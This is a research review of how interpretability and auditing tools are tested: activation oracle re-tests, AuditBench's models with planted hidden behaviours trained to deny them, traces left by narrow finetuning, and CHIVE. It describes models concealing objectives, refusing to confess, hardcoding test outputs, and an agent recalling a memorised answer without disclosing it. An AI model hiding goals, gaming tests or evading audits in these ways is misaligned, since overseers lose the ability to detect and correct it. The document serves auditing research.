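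The sycophancy task used everyday moral dilemmas on which Qwen reliably changed its verdict after a hint about the user's opinion. Qwen's written reasoning defended the new verdict without mentioning the user, and the oracle had to detect the influence. The re-testers measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen influenced answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen uninfluenced one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The oracle's AUC was 0.55 according to the post's summary and 0.60 according to its main text. The workshop paper says only that the oracle could not reliably tell influenced answers from uninfluenced ones.

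For comparison, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations, and it reached an AUC of 0.77. But they scored the probe on its own training data, so its lead over the oracle is probably exaggerated. The sample may also have been tiny. The post mentions about 200 suitable prompts but describes a data set of ten with the hint and ten without. If the scores come from only those twenty, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is compatible with both guessing and the probe's score.

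The missing-information task has the neatest design. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one without a key fact. For example, one problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and its partner gave only the floor area. They took 54 neutral phrases from Qwen's reasoning on the complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle received activations from the phrase alone. The words were identical, but a fact was missing from only one of the two problems, so a good oracle should have answered differently. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of cases where nothing was missing. According to the main text, it never identified the missing fact, although the summary lists one success.

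Finally, the re-testers asked the oracle why Qwen was about to backtrack. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with something like "Wait, let me verify the last step", and the preceding text may not show why. The re-testers collected 2,300 such moments from Qwen's work on arithmetic problems. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained.

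### Nearby text and the oracle's own knowledge

Even a correct answer about backtracking may reveal little about the model's reasoning, because the oracle may only be repeating a nearby word that anyone could read in the transcript.

To see how often this happened, Jakkli and colleagues took cases that the oracle had explained correctly and rewrote the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the words at the probed position the same. In one case, Qwen had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and in the edited version it checked only the last digit. The oracle correctly changed its answer to mention the last digit. It updated correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before the probed words. It didn't update in five cases and gave a new but wrong answer in two. The test can't show that the oracle reads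 only nearby words, because the keyword was often the best answer.

The oracle can also answer from facts it has already learned. The re-testers had previously found that Qwen models have learned facts about politically sensitive events in China but give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. They hoped an oracle could detect this concealment. But the oracle for a Qwen model is a Qwen model with extra training, so it has learned the same facts. It detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with Qwen's activations and in 7 of 9 without them. The extra training seems to have made Qwen less likely to withhold these facts. Nine attempts are too few to show that the activations made the oracle worse, but its successes don't show that it was reading them.

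The workshop paper recommends two standard checks for future work: using tasks on which nearby text can't help, and running the oracle without activations. The developers' test with invented people already guards fairly well against both problems, since the facts appeared neither in the prompt nor in the oracle's training, so the re-test doesn't undermine that evidence. It casts more doubt on whether a user can trust an oracle's answer to a new problem.

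### Where the oracle did well

The people who retested the oracle also reported tasks on which it had an advantage. The table compares it with a language model given only the few words the activations came from. The F1 score measures how well the predicted words match the real ones, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Oracle | Language model with the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the reason for backtracking from four options | 66% | 47% |
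| Predict the next words in Qwen's reasoning | F1 of 0.38 | F1 of 0.30 |
| Recover the previous words | F1 of 0.45 | F1 of 0.20 |

The first row is weak evidence because it covers only 15 questions, and the percentages correspond to ten correct answers against seven. The other two tasks closely resemble what the oracle was trained on.

A more useful success came from steering, in which researchers add a pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Jakkli and colleagues steered Qwen very slightly towards talking like a pirate. Its replies looked almost unchanged, and a language model that read them detected nothing, but the oracle described Qwen as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". With stronger steering, Qwen's replies eventually included "Ahoy, matey!"

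This may help explain the developers' good results. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow subject strongly biases its activations, even on unrelated text. A planted habit could therefore act much like the pirate pattern. Karvonen and colleagues knew about this problem and mixed ordinary conversations into the training data for most of their target models. For the Taboo models, these conversations made up 90% of the data. That should have weakened the bias, but nobody in either study measured how much of the oracle's success still depended on it.

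### The revised oracle

In June 2026, Karvonen and Nanda supervised a revision by Jan Bauer and Celeste De Schamphelaere, which put a developer and a re-tester on the same project. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the team blamed much of the vagueness on one of the original training sets. Its questions often asked for details that the activations probably didn't contain, which may have taught the oracle to guess. The team replaced them with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning. A language model wrote these questions to be hard to answer from the text so far but plausibly answerable from the activations. The team also trained the oracle on the target model's own writing, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers, and fed those activations in at greater strength.

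The team built a set of 11 tests called AObench to measure the effect. The overall score, adjusted so that chance performance is zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions contributed most to the gain. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The new questions initially led to more invented details, apparently because the oracle made more specific claims. The later changes raised the score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%.

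The team describes the revised oracle as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use. It still hallucinates frequently, and in many settings a user can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning. Oracles that the team trained for narrow tasks could match simple probes but never clearly beat them. The value of the extra layers is uncertain, since the full paper reports a further gain from them while the conference abstract reports no substantial uplift.

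The most important comparison may be one in a footnote of the full paper. The team trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held across tasks, an oracle would be no better for monitoring a model than another model trained to read transcripts. It could still show whether a particular activation contains a particular piece of information.

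AObench includes versions of the number, sycophancy, missing-information and backtracking tasks from the re-test, which makes it more demanding than the original four audits alone. But the team that improved the oracle also built the benchmark and could see the scores while working, so these tasks no longer provide an independent check.

By late 2026, the oracle's developers had acknowledged its main faults and partly repaired them, but the evidence for the repair came from the developers themselves. Some researchers were still using the original recipe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, uses such an oracle to check whether a model believes it is being tested. It does use some careful scoring practices, such as presenting the two possible answers in both orders.

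### What outsiders can get wrong

A user who doesn't know a tool well can make it look worse than it is. The revision team found that the original oracle often answered "No" whatever the question. It was right 50% of the time on their own sycophancy test, no better than guessing. They then ignored its final answer and scored each transcript by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes", which gave an AUC of 0.83.

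They suggest that the re-testers' poor result came from counting right answers, but the re-testers reported an AUC. Both accounts could be true if the re-testers calculated their AUC from the oracle's final yes-or-no answers, because an oracle that always output "No" would then score exactly 0.5. Otherwise, the gap must have some other cause, such as a different model or different questions.

The re-testers may also have given the oracle activations from too few tokens. Their backtracking test used only a handful. On a similar test with a smaller Qwen model, the revision team found that the original oracle's average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one token to 2.10 with fifty, which is still poor. With about twenty tokens, it scored as well as a language model that had the full text.

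Careful wording and repeated sampling also help. In an online version of the paper, the team reports that a small change to the wording of a yes-or-no question can shift accuracy by 20 percentage points. On the Taboo task, they asked the oracle for ten answers to each item and accepted an answer only when at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of items then had a usable answer. The re-test is therefore better evidence of what a new user gets from the released oracle than of what an expert can get from it.

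Outsiders can be biased too. A disappointing re-test of a popular tool makes a more interesting article than one showing that it works roughly as advertised. Critics also choose their tasks, and a critic who reports only a tool's worst results will understate how well it works. Some tasks may be unfair tests of any oracle. The revision team suspects that oracles can't solve the missing-information problems in AObench, because the target model doesn't detect that anything is missing.

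The oracle re-test has some protection against this. Jakkli and colleagues published the tasks on which the tool did well, admitted that they might have used it wrongly, and said they remained optimistic about the general approach. Nanda then helped to improve it. But Jakkli and colleagues don't report how they chose their tasks, so readers can't use their results to estimate a failure rate for safety work in general.

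### Sparse autoencoders in 2025

Unfamiliarity with a tool is a poor explanation for a failure reported by the people who built it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invented two widely used kinds of sparse autoencoder and released a large collection of trained ones. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, which described their attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes on the raw activations did better than classifiers that used the autoencoders' features, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

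Rajamanoharan and Nanda both took part in that work before they supervised the oracle re-test. The work reported negative results about their own tool after a large investment in it, which makes it harder to argue that they favor negative results. It also shows that developers sometimes publish their failures.

Two months earlier, Wu, Arora and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion as outsiders in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. Prompting worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to compare the average activations of texts with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from published labels of autoencoder features. However, *AxBench* isn't a neutral comparison, because it also introduced its own method, which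 did well at both tasks.

Later comparisons support the same conclusion, but they also show that results depend a lot on the set-up. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers steer a model to reply in a chosen language. Steering with a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. They also compare two studies of text classification. One found that autoencoder features had an advantage, and the other found that this advantage shrank when the rival classifier could use the activations more flexibly.

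The negative results mostly concern tasks where the user already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, the conditions in which a probe is strongest. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe in such cases and considering a sparse autoencoder when the aim is to discover something unexpected or to reuse one set of features across many questions. The negative results are much less informative about open-ended investigation, which is the use that developers' case studies usually illustrate.

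### Repeating the original tasks

Outsiders have also repeated the oracle developers' own tasks with small changes. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained new oracles for the Taboo models with the original recipe. The developers had always trained the oracle on a clean version of the model, before it learned its secret word. When Fornasiere and colleagues trained an oracle on a model that already had the secret word, the oracle was much worse at finding it. They suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything present in all its training examples. An auditor may have the same problem with a habit that a model picked up early in training, because there may be no clean version to train the oracle on.

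*When activation oracles learn not to read* reports a related result, in which an oracle trained on such a model could find the secret word but did not reveal it. The developers had collected activations while the Taboo models were answering questions about the secret. When Fornasiere and colleagues used prompts unrelated to the game, none of the oracles they tested recovered any of the words. Repeating the original task exactly would not have exposed either limit.

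Repeating a published analysis is even less informative when an AI agent does the work, because the agent's training data may include the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the parts of a network that human researchers had linked to a task. The agent ran experiments and explained what each part did, and another model judged how well its explanations matched the published ones. Across six such tasks, the agent looked competitive with the human experts.

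One of these tasks was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Without running any experiments, Claude could list the exact parts of the network from the published analysis and describe their roles. An evaluator could easily have overlooked this because, during the test, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. Claude could also guess the rough outline of another published analysis that it didn't seem to have memorised.

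Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the agent's experimental results to find out whether the agent was relying on memory. Its accuracy hardly changed until noise made up about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. The fall shows that memory alone can't explain the agent's success. Accuracy may have held steady before that point because the agent remembered the answer or because it was good at reading noisy data.

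A published explanation can also be an unreliable standard for grading. An earlier paper had described one part of a small model as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 varied texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could have lost marks for disagreeing with the paper. Grading only on whether final answers match also gives no credit for good research. A simpler system that read one fixed batch of results scored about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments.

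Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If an agent claims that two parts of a network do the same job, researchers can swap the parts' weights and see whether the model's output changes. In four of the five tasks they tried, groupings that did better on the swap test also tended to match the human experts' groupings more closely. The test can show that two parts are interchangeable, but researchers need other experiments to find out what the parts do.

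## Does it help if someone else plants the behaviour to be found?

In an auditing game, one person plants a behaviour in a model and others use the tool to look for it. Because they don't know what the behaviour is, they can't choose a question that suits their tool or interpret a vague output to fit an answer they already know. Failures can also be counted, because whoever planted the behaviour knows there was something to find.

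In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind game in which four teams of human investigators examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained themselves. The model secretly exploits flaws in reward models, and the developers of the natural-language autoencoder later tested their tool on it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams found the objective by inspecting active features.

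This is stronger evidence than a developer's case study, because the investigators didn't know the answer. But four teams and one model are far too few to estimate a success rate, and a team with several techniques might have succeeded without the autoencoder. The organisers also can't run the game again with the same people, who now know what to look for. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh every time.

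### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest test of this kind. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional chatbot called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, appear only when a relevant subject comes up.

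The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the team also trained them not to. The milder method used examples of good denials, and the harsher one, KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

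The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten predictions, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran every configuration 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

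Five of the extra tools work on the target's internals: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into likely next words), and two forms of steering. The other seven are black-box tools, which need only the target's text. With user sampling, for example, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out material from its training. Three of the black-box tools also have a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results.

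With plain chat, the agent reliably found behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. Scaffolded black-box tools gave the highest success rates, while user sampling without scaffolding brought only modest gains. Interpretability tools did less well than the scaffolded tools even on the models that suited them best, but some did better than plain chat. The activation oracle was the most effective of these, beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours in document-trained models with the milder confession training. Interpretability tools helped less on transcript-trained models and on models with the harsher confession training. On models with both transcript training and the harsher confession training, tools that had been useful elsewhere often made the agent worse.

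The same agent attempted every task with and without each tool, so the results measure how much each tool helped, which most case studies don't. They also help readers judge how much an individual success matters. One of the models opposed AI regulation, and the agent never discovered this by chatting with it.

| Extra tool | Runs that identified the opposition to AI regulation |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 16 |
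| Sparse autoencoder | 3 of 16 |
| Steering towards confession | 5 of 16 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 16 of 16 |

Sheshadri and colleagues describe one of the three autoencoder successes in detail. The tool showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy and uncovered the bias. A reader of only this account wouldn't know that the autoencoder failed in 13 of 16 runs, or that a tool with no access to the model's internals succeeded every time.

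The comparison puts some interpretability tools at a disadvantage. The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens each return a fixed set of results from 50 generic prompts. An agent that becomes suspicious about AI regulation can give the scaffolded tools a hint and get a hundred new samples on that subject, but it can't run the oracle on the conversation it has just had. Part of the black-box tools' lead may therefore come from how the team set up the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the scaffold matters as much as the underlying method, and that more work on the tools would probably improve the agent's results.

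### Evidence that the agent couldn't use

The team could test a tool in two ways before giving it to the agent. In one test, a model read the tool's output and made ten predictions without investigating further. In the other, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it, and the team counted the models for which at least a tenth of the output met that standard. Some tools did well in these tests but did little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

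The first of the three reasons they give is that agents use good tools too little, or badly. An agent with user sampling typically called the tool five to ten times and then went back to ordinary questions, even when instructed to use it often. With prefilling, which lets the agent write the opening words of the target's reply, the agent often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

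A tool can also distract the agent from an approach that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. Agents given transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, found the behaviours that appeared there but missed others that they would have found by chatting with the model.

The third problem is the most relevant to case studies. One target had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder produced a clearly related feature, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The connection is easy to see for anyone who already knows about the cheating, but someone who doesn't has to choose the feature from a long list and think of the right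 hypothesis. A judge who knows the answer, like a developer writing up a solved case, will tend to overrate how much the output would have helped at the time.

The gap may shrink with more capable agents, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. But a better agent would also find more by chatting, so the added benefit it gets from the tools could grow or shrink.

### Twelve models used for tuning

Full investigations are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used the stand-alone tests to adjust their tools, and reserved 12 of the 56 models for this. Those 12 models covered six behaviours, each planted in both ways, and all had the milder confession training. The team used them to decide, among other things, how strongly to steer and how strictly to filter the autoencoder's features.

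Researchers normally leave such models out of the final score because the tools have been fitted to them, but the published success rates here appear to include them. The model that opposes AI regulation is one of the twelve, and both the published autoencoder case and the oracle's most striking result come from it. The oracle beat plain chat eight times across 14 models, and six of those 14 were in the reserved set.

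The effect on the overall averages is probably modest. If tuning raised a tool's success rate by 20 points on the twelve models and had no effect on the others, the average over all 56 would rise by about 4 points. The same tuning would raise the average for the group of 14 by nearly 9 points, which matters more because that group provides the best evidence for interpretability tools. Most of the choices were also simple settings, which leave less room for overfitting than a redesign would. The team publishes a chart of results for every model and tool, so readers could work out the average for the other 44 models.

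None of the reserved models had the harsher confession training, so nobody had adjusted the tools for models that did. That may be one reason the tools performed badly on those models. It can't be the only reason, because the reserved set included transcript-trained models and the interpretability tools were less effective on those too.

### Traces left by narrow training

The large differences between types of model raise a problem for auditing games in general. The person who plants the behaviour, rather than the investigator, chooses the task, including how to plant the behaviour. If some methods leave behaviours that are easy for a certain tool to find, a test built on those methods will make the tool look better than it is, even if everyone is honest and the investigator doesn't know what was planted.

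Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easy planted behaviours can be. They studied 33 models of the kind that researchers call model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies of biology, because each has a planted trait for others to study. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some gave bad advice, some concealed a secret word, and one loved cats. For each, the researchers ran the model and its original version, before the planting, on 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five tokens they calculated the average difference in activations:

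δ = average of (h after planting − h before planting)

When the researchers converted δ into words, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the planted behaviour, depending on the type of model, even though the texts had nothing to do with that behaviour. They also added δ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

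They then gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to the two versions of the model. It identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. The difference was proportionally larger on details, where the agent with the results received a grade of at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

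Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training document is about baking, a model can predict the next word slightly better by always leaning towards baking. To test this, they removed the effect of δ from several models trained on false facts. The models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three base models they examined became better at predicting ordinary text. The result for the third was inconclusive because almost any change of this kind disrupted it.

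The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace of this sort. A tool could therefore do extremely well on the 33 models by detecting a trace that would be absent or much weaker if an unwanted behaviour arose during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their 56 models may be unrealistically easy for the same reason.

Minder and colleagues proposed fixing this by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the planted subject reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade fell below 2. However, some models also learned the false facts less well, and a weaker behaviour is harder to find even if the test is no more realistic.

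### One habit planted in many ways

Szablewski and colleagues separated these two effects by keeping the strength of the behaviour roughly constant while varying how they planted it. They used three harmless behaviours: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation was about military matters. They planted each one in two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, which have about a billion parameters each.

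Six of the seven training methods took a finished chatbot and trained it further on transcripts, documents or pairs of better and worse responses, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's makers have published its whole training process, so the researchers repeated one of its original stages, which used about 378,000 pairs of responses, and altered or added fewer than 2.5% of the pairs. The model therefore picked up the habit while it was learning everything else.

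For each habit, the researchers adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. The Italian-food models showed it on roughly 9% to 15% of food prompts, and most of the submarine models on about 75% to 80% of military ones. They also checked whether a language model could guess the habit from ordinary outputs, and excluded the submarine models where it could from the main results.

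Even so, the results varied widely with the training method. Models that acquired the habit during OLMo's original training stage were usually among the hardest targets for the activation oracle and for steering. Otherwise, the ranking of methods by difficulty could change from one habit to another, and it sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma. Rewriting the submarine data with a different procedure made the models harder to interpret, even though the habit and the training method stayed the same.

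The largest drop came from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. The researchers trained 96 students, none of which had the same base model as its teacher. The table gives the average accuracy of activation oracles.

| How the model acquired the habit | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Student of a transcript-trained teacher | 28.9% |
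| Student of a document-trained teacher | 21.7% |
| Student of a teacher trained on preferred responses | 5.6% |

Across all students of trained teachers, the average was 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easy partly because their training data are written in an unnatural style. A student sees only the teacher's answers, which mostly sound like an ordinary chatbot's, so it may not inherit that style.

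A developer could report an oracle's accuracy as 41.1% by testing it on the first row or 5.6% by testing it on the last, even though the planted habits are nearly equal in strength. Repeating either test wouldn't reveal the problem, just as it wouldn't reveal a favourable choice of tasks. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, the scores hardly changed, so noise explains little of the difference between training methods.

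The study also casts doubt on the remedy of mixing in unrelated text. In eight comparisons on OLMo, adding an equal amount of unrelated text substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two cases, substantially raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a consistent drop, but they used different tools and kept the amount of planted data fixed instead of the strength of the behaviour. Weaker behaviours may therefore explain some of that drop. AuditBench's models also differ in how strongly they show their behaviour, which could account for part of the difference between its easy and hard models.

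The models in the lottery study were tiny compared with those in AuditBench, and larger ones might behave differently. A harder target also isn't necessarily more realistic. The study planted a preference for Italian food by distillation from another model, and few unwanted behaviours in commercial chatbots are likely to have arisen that way. Nobody yet knows which method of planting best resembles how unwanted behaviours arise in practice, so it is sensible to test a tool on several and report each result separately.

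### How independent are the planters?

In most of this research, the people who plant the behaviours have some connection to the tools. Four of AuditBench's eight authors were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the other four worked at the company. One of them, Samuel Marks, also co-wrote the activation oracle paper and led the game with human teams. Minder and colleagues tested their own tool on 33 models. One of their co-authors had trained 20 of these, but the other 13 came from earlier projects.

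A shared employer or author can influence which behaviours seem worth planting, which training methods seem natural and how much effort each tool receives. That influence needn't favour interpretability. In AuditBench, the oracle that Marks had helped to develop had disappointing results, and the best performers were black-box tools with scaffolds built by the AuditBench team. AuditBench isn't a neutral comparison by Boulesteix and Eugster's standard, and the conflict of interest that most needs scrutiny involves the black-box tools. Minder and colleagues used their tool's success mainly as a warning about the models on which it had succeeded.

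Szablewski and colleagues are further from the developers. They worked at LASR Labs, a research programme in London, and invented none of the tools in their main comparison, though two of the oracle's developers, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, commented on drafts. Like other outsiders, they may have set up the tools less well than the developers would have. A large spread in the results would also make their paper more interesting, but they matched the strength of the habits, which made a large spread harder to get.

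Publishing the models and code makes these connections less worrying. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data, agent and scoring system, and versions of the models based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Szablewski and colleagues released their trained models and students with the data and code. Without the planters' cooperation, a sceptic can replace the agent, let it use the oracle on its own conversations, or add a tool that the original team ignored.

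Faults in the planted models also become easier to find when others can inspect them. Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in their own models. In about a fifth of the 11,060 transcripts they scanned, the target finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the harsher confession training, because on average 11% of the examples in that training data had the user's words where the chatbot's should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, this unintended behaviour could have distracted an investigator.

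Publishing the 14 behaviours also makes them less useful as a test, because developers can then adjust a tool until it finds them, and future AI investigators may have read the list during training. An organiser with no tool to promote could prevent this by varying how the behaviours are planted and keeping some of the models private until developers have submitted their tools.

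## What happens when tasks are sampled from ordinary use?

Outsiders who plant behaviours or write new tasks still choose which ones to include, and readers can't see the ideas they rejected. Researchers who sample tasks by a fixed rule, such as taking the first 5,000 prompts in a collection, give up most of that freedom because they don't pick individual prompts. Everyone also knows the total number of prompts from the start. The researchers still choose the collection and the rule, but readers can see both choices and judge whether the sample resembles their own work.

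Karvonen and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, the August 2026 paper that also contains the guessing test. In their main experiment, they examined whether interpretability tools help an investigator explain models' odd responses to ordinary prompts.

### From prompts to claims

Researchers can test an explanation's predictions even without a known right answer. If one phrase in a prompt causes a mistake, changing that phrase should make the mistake rarer. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, an automated pipeline that finds unexpected behaviours and tests predictions like this one.

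They started with a fixed slice of 4,714 prompts and sampled 30 responses to each one from every model they studied. About 91% of the collection came from WildChat, a public set of real conversations between people and chatbots, and most of the rest involved software tools or special instructions.

An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and rated how unexpected the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 5. It kept behaviours that scored at least 3 and appeared in at least 30% of the responses. For each one, it wrote a yes-or-no question to detect the behaviour in a single response, and this question stayed fixed. The investigator then ran 10 to 15 experiments, in which it edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and compared how often the behaviour occurred. Finally, a judge model scored how well the experiments supported the investigator's explanation, and the researchers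 kept investigations that averaged at least 8 out of 10.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that calculates:

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

randomNum(10, 2) picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma got it wrong in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to mistake "max" for the largest possible result.

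The researchers turned each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15, and dropped it otherwise. Renaming the parameters lowered the error rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit is true. When the investigator showed Gemma the function without the rest of the script, the error rate was 93%, so a claim about that edit would be false. Asking Gemma to look for bugs lowered the rate to 43%, a change of 44 points, so a claim about that edit would be dropped.

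Three further filters removed claims with vague causes, claims that a second agent couldn't reproduce, and claims about edits that changed several things at once.

| Stage | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 4,714 | 4,714 |
| Investigations | 1,408 | 1,320 |
| Claims | 4,433 | 4,041 |
| Concrete cause, with equal numbers of true and false claims | 1,637 | 1,870 |
| Reproduced by a second agent | 1,433 | 1,666 |
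| Only one thing changed | 1,294 | 1,497 |

The selection of behaviours still depended partly on the researchers' taste. Early versions of the screening step flagged dull and repetitive behaviours, so the researchers read its output and revised its instructions and examples many times. But they judged which behaviours were interesting before any tool had been tried on them, so their choices are much less likely to favour a tool than a developer's selection of the tool's best results.

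### A test of three tools

Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI predictor to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline, the predictor saw only the claim and the transcript of the conversation. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool. With the activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about the model's activations there. With either autoencoder, it chose up to 32 positions per call. The natural-language autoencoder returned a description for each position, and the sparse autoencoder returned a list of active features.

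The table gives each predictor's AUC on the claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B, even when Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering.

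The researchers tried hard to improve the tools' results. With Opus as the predictor, they varied the number of calls per claim from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64. The difference from the baseline was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. They rewrote the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool. For some short transcripts, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token, so it couldn't miss anything by choosing the wrong positions. None of this helped, which makes the null result more convincing because tuning usually makes a tool look better. The test could still have missed a very small benefit.

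The researchers also knew the tools well, since all four had worked on the original activation oracles and three on the natural-language autoencoder. Like Google DeepMind's team with sparse autoencoders, they reported a failure of tools they had helped to build. However, they had a new pipeline to promote, and disappointing results for existing tools make a new test look more necessary. But they released their code and data, so anyone who suspects they set the tools up badly can try a different setup.

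### Seventy possible success stories

The tools did change the predictor's estimates, sometimes for the better. In one case, a user wanted a small model for building a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave a 50% probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can and can't generate text, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 25%. The lower estimate was more accurate, because the edit didn't change Gemma's recommendation.

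In another case, Gemma had to look up information about streamers on Twitch, a video site, and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied it from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without those descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

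The published percentages imply that, across the 1,294 claims about Gemma, the natural-language autoencoder turned about 70 wrong answers into right ones and about 100 right answers into wrong ones. Some of these changes would probably have occurred if the predictor had simply tried again. A developer could still have published a paper containing only the 70 successes, all of them accurate and all with a baseline that failed. Because the researchers sampled the tasks and counted all of them, readers can see that the tool produced no net benefit.

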